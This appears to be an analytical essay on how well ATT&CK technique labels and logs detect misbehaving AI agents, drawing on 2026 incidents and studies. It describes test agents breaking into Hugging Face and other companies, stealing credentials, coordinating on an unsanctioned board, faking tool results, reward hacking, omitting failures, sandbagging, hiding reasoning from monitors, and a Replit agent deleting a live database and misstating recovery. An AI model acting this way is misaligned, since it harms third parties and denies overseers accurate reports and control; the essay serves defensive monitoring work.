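Analysts sometimes work out which group is behind an intrusion from the set of techniques used in it. *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches et al., 2026) examines whether this still works when AI agents carry out the intrusion. An advanced persistent threat (APT) is a skilled group that usually works for a state.

The researchers told agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 to each imitate one of five groups: APT28, APT29 and APT44 from Russia, APT41 from China, and Lazarus from North Korea. Each agent received a prompt based on MITRE's page about its group. It then attacked one of two practice networks, defended by another AI agent that had a 30-minute head start. The researchers ran 20 experiments of about six hours each, one for each combination of the five groups, two networks and two defender models.

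All ten attacks on the first network, a model of a company with about 20 machines, succeeded to some degree. On the second network, which modelled two organizations with strict barriers between their parts, attackers took over machines in only one of ten experiments, after the defender's session had ended.

On the company network, 55 to 80 percent of the techniques the agents used appeared in the official profile of the group they were imitating. The share was lowest for Lazarus (21 of 38 techniques) and highest for APT29 (33 of 41). An agent imitating APT28 carried out the most varied attack, using 41 distinct techniques, counting sub-techniques. On the harder network, Balassone and colleagues report 3 to 17 techniques per experiment, although their list of individual experiments includes one with 21 and one with 24.

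The 55 to 80 percent range measures how closely the agents matched a profile, not how accurately anyone labelled their actions. Even with perfect labels, an agent that strayed from its assigned group would score low. A language model drafted the labels in this study from the logs, and a person corrected them.

The profiles were also a poor way to tell the agents apart. All 20 agents began by scanning the network, looking for services and guessing passwords. In eight of the ten attacks on the company network, the agent took over Velociraptor, the defenders' tool for managing computers, although no group's profile included that instruction. Differences between the groups appeared mainly in the later stages of the attacks. The list of techniques therefore depended heavily on how far the agent got and what was available on the network.

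A defender would have similar trouble recognizing a particular agent by its techniques. Human intruders also scan networks and guess passwords, so those labels would not show that an AI system was involved. Balassone and colleagues used only one attacking model and one main software framework, and other systems might behave more distinctively. These agents had also been told to attack. A misbehaving agent has no official profile to match, and it may use only the tools its normal job requires.

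### Choosing records for each threat

A defender can also work in the opposite direction, from a threat to the records that would reveal it. The position paper *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, February 2026) does this for 14 categories of threat, including prompt injection, data leaks, endless loops and misuse. For each category, it identifies ways the threat can arise, records that might expose it, and the stage of the application's work at which to log them.

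For instructions hidden in a retrieved document, they recommend logging the document's source, its rank in the search results and a hash (a short code that changes if the text does). A monitor can then check whether someone altered the document or whether it repeatedly appears before safety violations. For instructions hidden in a tool's output, the monitor should look for unexpected fields, unusually long text and commands where the application expected data.

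Most of these records come from the transcript or the application, so they would complement the system events that Trace2ATT&CK uses. Some of the proposed signs would raise many false alarms with coding agents. Zhang and colleagues suggest watching for "###" because attackers use it to imitate a boundary in the prompt, but it also marks ordinary headings in software documentation. The 14 categories mostly cover hijacks, misuse and technical failures, and none is specifically about an agent that exceeds its user's limits.

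### Joining a tool call to the processes it started

A monitor that uses records of both tool calls and system events has to match each call to the right events, which may be scattered among hundreds of others from the same minute.

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) combines three clues: which processes descend from the agent, which events occur within 100 to 500 milliseconds of the model's response, and which file names, addresses or commands appear in both records. It reads the agent's exchanges with the model on the agent's own computer, before encryption or after decryption, so it does not depend on the agent's software to keep a transcript.

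In one test, a project's instructions led a coding agent to a web page with a hidden command, and the agent sent the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight recorded the attack from the page visit to the upload and merged 521 events into 37. A second language model then flagged the agent's actions as not fitting its task.

All three clues can fail if the effect comes later. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent writes a script and adds it to cron, the Linux scheduler. An hour later, cron runs the script, which opens a connection to an attacker. The new process descends from cron instead of the agent, the connection falls well outside the time window, and matching names can only suggest a link. Trace2ATT&CK has the same gap because it keeps only the descendants of one shell.

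AgentLoupe deals with this by labelling the files themselves. It gives each new prompt a number, which passes to the processes the agent starts and to any file they write. Any other program that opens or runs such a file also gets the number. In the cron test, this connected the later attack to the original request. In another test, an agent wrote a harmful instruction into AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions for coding agents, and AgentLoupe linked that instruction to the command a later session ran. The tool slowed three coding tasks by 4.5 to 8 percent.

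Bao and colleagues have not yet measured how often these links are correct. If an agent edits a settings file that many programs read, the number could spread to processes that have little to do with the agent. Time limits and lists of excluded files reduce this problem, but too short a limit would miss the delayed effects that AgentLoupe is meant to catch. The numbers are also stored on one machine, so if an agent logs in to another server and runs a command there, the defender still has to match accounts, addresses and times across the two sets of logs.

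## Test agents that entered real systems in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched the records of its own tests and found that Claude models had entered other organizations' systems. In August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that agents had taken unsanctioned actions during its cybersecurity tests. Nobody had asked the agents to attack these organizations, and no outsider had redirected them, so these are cases of misbehavior. Much of what the agents did matches techniques in ATT&CK, including stealing credentials, moving between machines and copying private data.

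### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Each agent received a target program, a specified flaw and the job of retrieving a "flag", a piece of secret data that proves the attack worked. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the instructions allowed agents to use only the specified flaw. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt investigated the incident for METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from AI. The agents were supposed to work without contact with one another or the internet.

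Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that no model has ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks. Agents with such tasks looked for ways to cheat, and on 8 July one of them began leaving messages on an internal server that supplies software packages. About 1,200 agents found this message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. They soon worked out how to generate the flags without attacking anything, but they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained that way.

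About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly to learn how the scorer worked. Around 95 percent of them ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. Both models ran without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products. On 10 July the agents found Hugging Face user credentials exposed online, and early the next day they obtained credentials from its production systems. By 13 July they had run commands on 41 production machines, gained administrator access to a computer cluster and downloaded four private code repositories.

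Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company uses a language model to sort through security telemetry, and a combination of signals exposed the attack. It cut off the agents on 13 July, a little over two days after they obtained the first production credentials. Hugging Face later counted about 17,600 attacker actions, which it recovered from the agents' logs on a code sandbox, as quoted by the blogger skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*.

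When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it correctly described credential theft and lateral movement. It did not know which model was involved, and it had reported the attack to law enforcement. Its evidence was enough to label the techniques, but not to determine whether a criminal had misused a model or a model had misbehaved in someone's test.

OpenAI had earlier warnings. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected a port sweep, a scan for services running on a network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the package server to exchange messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 4 July, heavy traffic from agents crashed the package server, and an alert the next day led responders to evidence that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed cyber tests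 on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet within a day.

The alarm that finally led OpenAI to the Hugging Face attack came on 19 July, more than eleven days later. It concerned unusual identity-related calls during a separate takeover of OpenAI's own infrastructure. Responders found the connection on 20 July, nine days after the break-in, when they discovered Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored with an outside service.

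Even the final response took more than five hours, from the alarm at 12:03 UTC until responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37. During that time, agents read 956 secrets from a cloud store and took control of a machine outside their container, according to OpenAI's timeline. OpenAI believes that its current monitoring of agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face, but it based that estimate on testing a monitor on an incident whose outcome it already knew.

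The transcripts were rich evidence but hard to use. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 of them, many of them millions of tokens long, and relied heavily on AI agents to read them. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated those and checked their method against exact times for 20 tool calls. Without a time for each action, it is difficult to match a tool call to an event in a system log.

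At least 96 transcripts also contained tool results that agents had deliberately faked, in some cases by making the record show one command while another ran. Once an agent can alter the software that returns tool results, those results are no longer better evidence than the agent's own account. All the fakes the investigators found were small, obvious tests, and the steps that set them up remained visible. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. This is hard to reconcile with the faked results in the investigators' transcripts, unless the monitors use a different log.

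### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic's incidents happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a test machine and retrieve a flag. According to its prompts, Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration at an outside testing company had left the connection open.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first three cases. Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target, found a real company with the same name and attacked it, reaching a database with several hundred rows of production data. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped after concluding that the company was real.

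Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen real systems installed it, including a security company's malware scanner. Claude then used credentials from that scanner to enter more of the company's systems. In the fourth case, which Anthropic found later, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after it could not abort its task.

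PyPI's automated security systems removed the package after about an hour. Otherwise, nobody seems to have noticed the attacks until Anthropic started looking. Prompted by OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July and found three incidents the next day, the earliest from April. The two affected organizations it had reached by 30 July had not detected the activity. The fourth incident, from January, came to light in August in transcripts that the first search had missed.

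In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because Claude had apparently believed the targets were simulated. But after studying them further, Anthropic concluded in its September alignment assessment that the models had acted recklessly and had interpreted evidence in ways that favored continuing the task. It was most concerned about Mythos 5, which kept saying it was in a simulation despite clear signs that it was not.

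None of the four prompts listed which systems were in scope or limited where Claude could look for the flag, so it is harder to say that Claude broke an instruction here than in the OpenAI case. Anthropic argues that Claude should have recognized the limit anyway. A person hired to attack a practice network would be expected to know that a stranger's database was off limits, but a monitoring rule covers that limit only if somebody writes it into the rule.

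### The UK institute's 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of its 122 test runs (about 8 percent). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the institute reported the incident on 4 August and that the model, Claude Mythos 5, had acted without authorization on the live internet. As in the other tests, the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards so that the testers could measure its capabilities.

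In OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests, a successful connection to an outside website was already a sign that something had gone wrong, but the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. Monitoring the institute's tests would therefore require knowing what the model was allowed to do online.

### The reported actions by tactic

The table sorts actions from the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents under the nearest ATT&CK heading. Supply chain compromise is a technique that ATT&CK lists under the initial access tactic. Social engineering is broader than any one tactic but is a useful heading for attempts to get something by manipulating a person.

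| Heading | What the agents did | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Credential access | OpenAI's agents collected Hugging Face user tokens and production credentials. Mythos 5 took a security company's credentials. | Good |
| Lateral movement | OpenAI's agents spread from Hugging Face's data-processing machines into other clusters, and later through OpenAI's own infrastructure. | Good |
| Supply chain compromise | Mythos 5 published a malicious package. OpenAI's agents replaced a trusted software image on the package server, although OpenAI found no evidence that anyone ran it. | Good |
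| Social engineering | One of OpenAI's agents proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, but another vetoed the idea. A third chose a stolen account that looked more likely to win approval for access. | Partial |
| Exfiltration | OpenAI's agents copied private code and datasets out of Hugging Face. | Good |
| Stealth | OpenAI's agents gave malicious code changes harmless-sounding descriptions and faked tool results in their transcripts. | Partial |
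| None | About 1,200 agents coordinated on an unsanctioned message board. | No entry |
| None | Agents ended their own runs to give others information about the scorer. | No entry |
| None | Opus 4.7 carried on after recognizing that its target was a real company. | No entry |

The message board mainly connected agents that were working on their own assignments and asking one another for help. Command and control, the tactic that covers how intruders communicate with machines they have taken over, describes a different relationship, so a rule written for it would be a poor match for the board. Some of the agents' traffic does fit that tactic, since they sent instructions to compromised machines at Hugging Face.

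The board greatly affected the outcome. Wijk and colleagues found that more than 90 percent of the 533 agents already active on it soon joined the attack. They also think the agents reached some milestones together that none could have reached alone. Citing the UK institute's report, they note that other companies' agents have also set up improvised message boards.

### The same technique against two targets

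A security team that found these events in its logs could easily label most of them with ATT&CK, though not the message board or the agents' decisions to carry on. But the agents had instructions to attack something, and an agent that followed those instructions would receive many of the same labels.

According to OpenAI's timeline for 19 July, agents were using stolen access at 16:35 UTC to create a privileged workload on OpenAI's own cluster. At 17:34, an agent exploited a memory flaw in a benchmark program and captured its flag, which the timeline records as solving the intended challenge. Both involved getting a computer to do something its defenses should have prevented, but only the first was an attack on a system the agents had no permission to touch.

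The agents often understood this distinction. One wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." ATT&CK techniques have no field for recording which systems an agent was authorized to attack. Defenders rarely need one when they use the catalogue against outside intruders, who have no permission to attack any part of the victim's network. Once a defender has established that an intruder is present, the technique is enough to show that the action was hostile. When an agent that has been given a target uses the same technique, it may be carrying out its assignment or violating it, depending on which system it attacks.

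The port sweep in June shows how this can affect a response. OpenAI's tool correctly detected scanning, but responders would also expect scanning from an agent ordered to attack a server. OpenAI does not explain why the on-call staff let the run continue, but they could not tell from the alarm whether the scan had gone beyond the assigned target.

When Anthropic reran parts of the Opus 4.7 transcripts with added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. But in a related test of Mythos 5, making it clearer that the environment was real had little effect on the model's actions until the evidence was unambiguous.

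Anthropic's widest search for further incidents covered roughly 481 million transcripts. It began by looking for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, so it did not rely on techniques either. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts this step picked out. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. A search for exploitation techniques would have been much less useful for the cybersecurity tests, since almost every successful run should contain some.

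### What a rule would need

To distinguish an agent's assigned actions from violations, a rule needs a list of permitted targets, the agent's identity and the scope of its task. For example, in a hypothetical exercise, run 12 must break into server A and run 13 must break into server B. Both may download software from a package server.

| Event | Technique label | What the rule can look up | Alarm |
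|---|---|---|---|
| Run 12 exploits server A | Exploitation of Remote Services (T1210) | Server A is run 12's target | No |
| Run 12 exploits server B | Exploitation of Remote Services (T1210) | Server B belongs to run 13 | Yes |
| Run 12 uploads a malicious package to the package server | Supply Chain Compromise (T1195) | Run 12 may only download from that server | Yes |
| An account shared by both runs exploits server B | Exploitation of Remote Services (T1210) | The log does not show which run acted | Cannot decide |

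The list of targets has to identify exact systems. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company because its name matched the fictional company's, so a list containing only the name would have allowed the attack. The rule also has to run where the final destination is visible. OpenAI's agents reached the internet through the package server, which they had permission to use. A log taken inside an agent's sandbox could therefore show an ordinary internal connection while the request went on to Hugging Face.

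At OpenAI, it was hard to tell which test run had done what, because many runs used the same credential for the server before it was rebuilt in July. The agents had a similar problem on their message board, where anyone could post under any name. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically. Wijk and colleagues counted at least 19 agents that posted public keys and 429 signed messages by the end of 13 July. A company can avoid the problem by giving each run its own account and recording which task the account belongs to.

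Scope covers what an agent may do to a permitted target. An ExploitGym agent was allowed to attack its assigned program only through the specified flaw, so attacking that program through a different flaw would break the rules. A detection rule that checks only destinations would miss this. A monitor would need to compare the agent's method with the task's instructions, usually by reading the transcript.

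Information about scope should come from the people who set the task, because agents can give one another permission. On the message board, the agents used words such as "hold" and "veto" to control who did what. One agent reasoned that it was free to see what some newly found cloud credentials could reach, because no one on the board had placed a hold on them. An AI system helping with the investigation made a similar mistake when it suggested that a malicious code change might be less worrying because other agents on the board had approved it.

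An agent's mistaken account of its situation can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run ends. These monitors caught the other incidents but missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. A rule that checked the upload's destination against a list of permitted systems would not have relied on the model's account.

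### Ordinary office work

Most companies do not ask their agents to attack anything. An agent that reconciles invoices has no test server to break into, and its employer would never authorize it to exploit another machine, publish malware or take over a cluster. No target is permitted for those techniques, so the label alone is enough to show that the agent has done something wrong. The labels were ambiguous in these incidents largely because the agents were doing hacking exercises, and that ambiguity would matter much less for an agent doing accounting work.

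The safeguards on Anthropic's public models work partly on this principle. Anthropic found that the classifiers on Claude Fable 5, which block cyberattacks, would have stopped the three incidents it studied in depth. It leaves such safeguards off during cybersecurity tests to measure what a model can do. A defender whose agents have no legitimate reason to attack anything can keep them on.

This reply doesn't apply to routine actions such as reading configuration files or logging in to other machines. For those, the defender still needs to know what the job requires.

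It is also unclear how often agents would use the more serious techniques in ordinary use. Anthropic believes the behavior in its incidents is unlikely when nobody tells Claude to conduct a cyberattack. OpenAI found in preliminary experiments that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the software and instructions used in its products. However, those experiments still used hacking tasks rather than office work.

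OpenAI's account of its training runs includes a few more relevant cases. In May, an agent completing a spreadsheet could not open the linked files, so it tried to compromise the package server to get internet access. Another agent had to make a post with a specified time on a practice social media site. The site did not let it set the time, so it gave itself administrator rights on the machine and changed the time that way. Neither task involved hacking, so an alarm for attempting an exploit or gaining privileges would have been informative even without a list of targets.

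In May, a third agent looking for a missing protein database file searched Hugging Face using someone else's access token, which was already exposed online. In a log, that search could look like any other request from a logged-in user unless the defender knew which tokens the agent had been given.

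## Cheating, false reports and destructive mistakes by agents

*Reward Hacking in the Wild*, a project that gathers complaints about AI agents from public posts, has published 3,607 of them. The project's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* attributes at most 8 percent of incidents to unauthorized access and misuse of credentials, the categories closest to an intrusion, and 43 percent to what it calls overeagerness. Nobody has verified the reports, and a language model sorted them, so the percentages are rough. Still, they suggest that much of what annoys people about agents does not resemble a break-in. For example, an agent may cheat on a task, leave a failure out of its closing message, or delete something that other people need. ATT&CK describes deletion fairly well but hardly covers cheating or unreported failures.

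### Cheating on ordinary tasks

An agent that satisfies the check on a task without doing the task properly is "reward hacking". The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026, and it includes a benchmark of how often agents do this on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. It counts as cheating if an agent tampers with the scorer, reaches the goal in a way that undermines its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. Gray Swan averages the share of runs with cheating across the scenarios.

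| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

A model that cheated in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the other 24 would score 0.8 percent. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so the exact order of the best few models means little, but the gap between them and Gemini 3.8 Flash is much too large to be due to chance. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, although it also sells private ones to AI developers.

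A low score may make a model look safer than it is if the model can tell that it is being tested. OpenAI found more signs of this awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private, which prevents developers from training on them, but a model could still guess that a scenario is artificial.

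In one scenario, the agent has to free up space in a build cache, where several teams store compiled files. One agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. A system log would show an account deleting a file it had permission to delete, on a task that called for deleting files. To detect the problem, a monitor would have to know that the other team still needed the file.

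Whether something counts as cheating can also depend on a few words in the task. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) repeated an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra plays chess to measure "your ability" on a machine that also has a strong chess program. Astra used the program in all 20 games and never mentioned it in its final output. Hoang then defined "your own ability" as the model's own knowledge and reasoning, and Astra stopped using the program in all five further games. The sample is small, but the change suggests that Astra had taken the original wording to allow the program. A rule that raised an alarm whenever the program started would not have distinguished between the two readings. Astra's failure to mention the program is easier to judge, because a person measuring chess ability would want to know about its use on either reading.

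### Reports that leave out the failure

GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest cheating rate on Gray Swan's list but reports problems less reliably than its predecessor. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) says both new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception". Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions.

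*What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you* (Owen, 2026) repeats a news report's claim that Astra is twice as likely to hide coding failures. How much this matters depends on the starting rate, since a rise from 1 to 2 percent would trouble a company much less than a rise from 20 to 40 percent.

Suppose an agent has to reconcile two sales files, but one of them does not exist. The agent uses last month's copy instead and reports that the accounts agree. An administrator could set Linux to log failed attempts to open files, but the log would record this failure along with a great many harmless ones, because programs routinely look for libraries and settings in several places before they find them. In the transcript, a tool result shows the error, but the agent's final message does not mention it. A monitor has to compare the two and decide whether the user would have wanted to know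 about the missing file.

Real sessions contain such reports too. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 coding sessions for Transluce, an AI research organization. About 2 percent of the sessions, or roughly 170, contained a severe case of misrepresented success, and a similar share contained severe evasion of monitoring. In one session, an agent converting integration tests to a new format removed a failing test it could not convert, noted the removal in its reasoning, and then told the user that the tests were converted. Other agents falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work.

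Anyone who read the reasoning alongside the closing message would easily have found the false claim about the tests. A user who saw only the summary, with its row of green check marks, would probably have accepted it.

### A deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He reported on X that the agent had deleted the application's live database during a freeze, when it was supposed to change nothing. The agent then told him that he could not restore the data by rolling back to an earlier version, but he tried it and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion, called it unacceptable, and announced that Replit would keep development databases separate from live ones.

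ATT&CK's Data Destruction technique (T1485) covers intruders who destroy data to make systems or services unavailable. It fits what happened to the database, but there was no intruder and no sign that the agent wanted to interrupt anything. An analyst who received an alarm with this label would look for an attacker and might lock accounts or disconnect machines. The more useful response here was to restore the data and remove the agent's access to the live database.

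Detection also depends on which log is monitored. One short command can delete a whole database table, and a rule that counts deleted files on the developer's computer will miss it because the deletion happens on the database server. The database's own log would show the deletion if an administrator had turned on that kind of logging, but by then the data would be gone. Masad's remedy, separating the databases, is meant to prevent the loss in the first place.

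Reward Hacking in the Wild includes 622 complaints that involve destructive actions and 45 that involve tampering with tests. Test tampering is probably more underreported than destructive actions, because people notice a missing database sooner than a weakened test.

### Ten behaviors compared with the catalogue

| Behavior | ATT&CK technique | Record that would show it | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
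| Editing a test so that it passes | None | Transcript, version history | Editing project files is normal work, and only the changed line gives it away |
| Reading hidden answers to a test | Partial: Data from Local System (T1005) | System log, if it records file reads | The technique covers collecting local files, but the task decides which files are off limits |
| Changing the program that scores the work | Partial: Stored Data Manipulation (T1565.001) | System log, version history | An intruder may also alter data to influence an outcome, but the detection advice covers other kinds of file |
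| Inventing a result | None | Transcript, checked against tool results and the system log | The agent writes a false sentence, which produces no event of its own |
| Leaving out a failure | None | Transcript | The evidence is an error in one place and silence in another |
| Claiming an approval that nobody gave | None | Transcript, checked against the reviewer's record | The claim looks like any other text |
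| Exceeding the requested scope | Partial: depends on the extra action | Transcript for the request, system log for the action | Some extra actions have a technique, but going beyond a request does not |
| Deleting live data | Match: Data Destruction (T1485) | System log or database log | The effect is the same as in an attack |
| Using a credential found by chance | Match: Credentials In Files (T1552.001), then Valid Accounts (T1078) | System log for the read and the login, transcript for what the user allowed | An intruder would take the same steps |
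| Doing deliberately poor work | None | Often neither record; repeated tests may help | The agent takes normal steps and does them badly |

Both full matches involve access or the damage someone does with it, which the catalogue usually covers. In the five rows with no technique, the agent does the job it was given with access it already has, and the harm is in the content of the work or in what the agent writes about it. An operating system records that a program saved a file, but not whether the figures in the file are correct.

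ATT&CK covers only some of the actions an agent might take when it exceeds the scope of its task. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks, including by taking actions nobody had requested, though it did so rarely. If the user asks for one corrected function and the agent also rewrites the login system, every step is ordinary programming. If the agent also logs in to another server, ATT&CK has a technique for the login, but the label doesn't show that it was unauthorized, as in the 2026 break-ins.

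MITRE could add an entry for weakening a test. This would give analysts a name for the behavior, but a human or machine reviewer would still have to judge each edit.

The system log can help catch false claims. If an agent writes that all tests passed but the log shows that no test program started that day, the claim is false. To make this check, a monitor has to find the claim in the transcript and work out which events the log should contain if it were true. The check would not catch an agent that ran the tests but exaggerated the results.

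Deliberately poor work, or sandbagging, is harder to detect than anything else in the table. OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors and found that the model could underperform in evaluations without being detected. From the outside, a weak answer given on purpose looks the same as one given in good faith. A company could run the same task several times or compare the result with the agent's usual standard, but a model that consistently underperformed would pass both checks.

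### Monitors that read transcripts

Software that looks for these behaviors usually gives a transcript to a language model and asks whether the agent cheated or misled anyone. HackBench, a benchmark from Meta researchers, measures how well models do this on transcripts of agents doing AI research. *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准* (杨, 2026) reports that it contains 169 transcripts, 41 with naturally occurring cheating and 128 in which the researchers inserted a cheat and adjusted the later output to match. People checked every transcript and marked the exact commands used to cheat.

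The transcripts have a median length of more than a million characters and an average of 264 shell commands, usually only one of which is the cheat. The monitor has to identify that command. Claude Opus 5 had the highest F1 score, 64.88, followed by Muse Wonder with 61.47. All the other models scored below 53. F1 combines precision with the detection rate, here on a scale of 0 to 100. If Opus 5's precision and detection rate were equal, about one in three commands it flagged would not be cheats, and it would miss about one in three cheats. Some of the weaker models flagged many normal commands, while others raised few false alarms but missed much of the cheating.

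This scoring is probably stricter than a company needs, because a monitor that flags the right session but the wrong command still gives a reviewer a place to start investigating. However, all 169 transcripts contain a cheat, so the benchmark cannot be used to measure the false positive rate on honest sessions.

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that a monitor with access to the agent's reasoning caught far more cheating on coding tasks than one that saw only actions and outputs. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a finding that the agent's reasoning gives an explicit rationale in 72 percent of reward hacking episodes. In the other 28 percent, a monitor would have to recognize the cheat from the actions alone. Even an explicit rationale could mislead a monitor, because agents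 often describe an exploit as legitimate problem-solving.

Reasoning may also become less informative. When Baker and colleagues trained a model to avoid reasoning that the monitor flagged, it kept cheating but hid its intent. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information there. In a simulation on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, OpenAI found that Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehavior as Sol. The lower count could mean that Astra behaved better, or that the monitor missed more of its misbehavior because its reasoning revealed less. Human reviewers could estimate how much the monitor missed by reading a random sample of unflagged sessions.

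NIST, the US standards institute, used a transcript review tool to find cases in which agents cheated on AI benchmarks, for example by obtaining information that a realistic version of the task would not have given them. People confirmed each case of successful cheating before NIST counted it. This check removes false positives from the published figures but does not find cheating that the tool missed, and NIST warns that its counts describe only what the tool detected.

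A monitor built on a language model can also misbehave. In simulations by Anthropic, models acting as agents mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. Anthropic wrote high stakes into the scenarios and presents the results as early warnings. A company that uses one model to grade another's transcripts still has a reason to check some of the grades by hand.

*Documented AI Agent Incidents* gives a more optimistic view of monitoring. In 25 of the cases it describes, the agent both overstepped its limits and deceived someone, and in 5 it took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. In none did the agent effectively disable a monitor or erase the evidence from its transcript or other logs, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. But the models overlooked many of the cheating commands in HackBench, even though those were also there to read.

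Even a correct alarm may come too late if agents share their work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. When the agents knew that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before seeing anything from a teammate. After seeing a cheat that had been accepted, 94 percent cheated, and 34 percent still cheated after seeing one that an AI reviewer had rejected.

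The habit also carried over to new work. On a fresh problem with an empty record, 70 percent of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. A team that detects a cheat should therefore reject the work, remove the cheat from the shared record, and find out which agents have already read it. Logs of the shared record are a better source for this than any one agent's transcript.

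### One layer among several

ATT&CK was not designed to judge the quality of work. Companies rely on managers, auditors and code reviewers, rather than intrusion alarms, to catch an employee who pads a report, and the same division makes sense for agents. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes training, sandboxes, safeguards that block actions, and monitoring as layers that work together. Rules based on ATT&CK techniques can be part of the monitoring. They are suited to detecting stolen credentials and mass deletion, while a transcript monitor looks for false reports and a reviewer reads the changes to the tests.

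The reply holds as long as nobody takes high ATT&CK coverage to mean that a company would notice its agents misbehaving. Half the rows in the table have no ATT&CK technique for a detection rule to cover.

Defenders can sometimes catch cheating with a simple rule by planting opportunities to cheat. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, argues that human inspection and language-model judges can both be unreliable. Efroni therefore plants such opportunities in a set of terminal and coding tasks, so that a program can detect whether an agent took one. A company could do something similar by leaving a file of fake test answers in a project and raising an alarm when an agent opens it. This would catch only agents that cheat by looking for answers, and the rule would have to account for false alarms, because an agent that searches the whole project for a word will also open the file.

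## How ATLAS, ATT&amp;CK and official guidance have added AI agents

MITRE added AI-related techniques to ATT&CK in both of its main 2026 releases and has expanded ATLAS, a companion catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The new entries describe intruders who use AI or attack it. For agents that cause harm without an intruder, defenders have to turn to a risk list from OWASP (a software security nonprofit), older work on insider threats, and guidance that three US agencies issued in October 2026.

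### ATT&CK versions 19 and 20

ATT&CK version 19, released on 28 April 2026, has entries on querying public AI services and on generating content. For example, an intruder might ask a chatbot about a company's suppliers, then have it write an email in one supplier's style. Both entries cover misuse of a model as an intruder's tool. Most of the evidence is on the AI provider's servers, where the target company cannot see it. The entries would also make poor alarms for a company's own agents, which query models and generate content all day.

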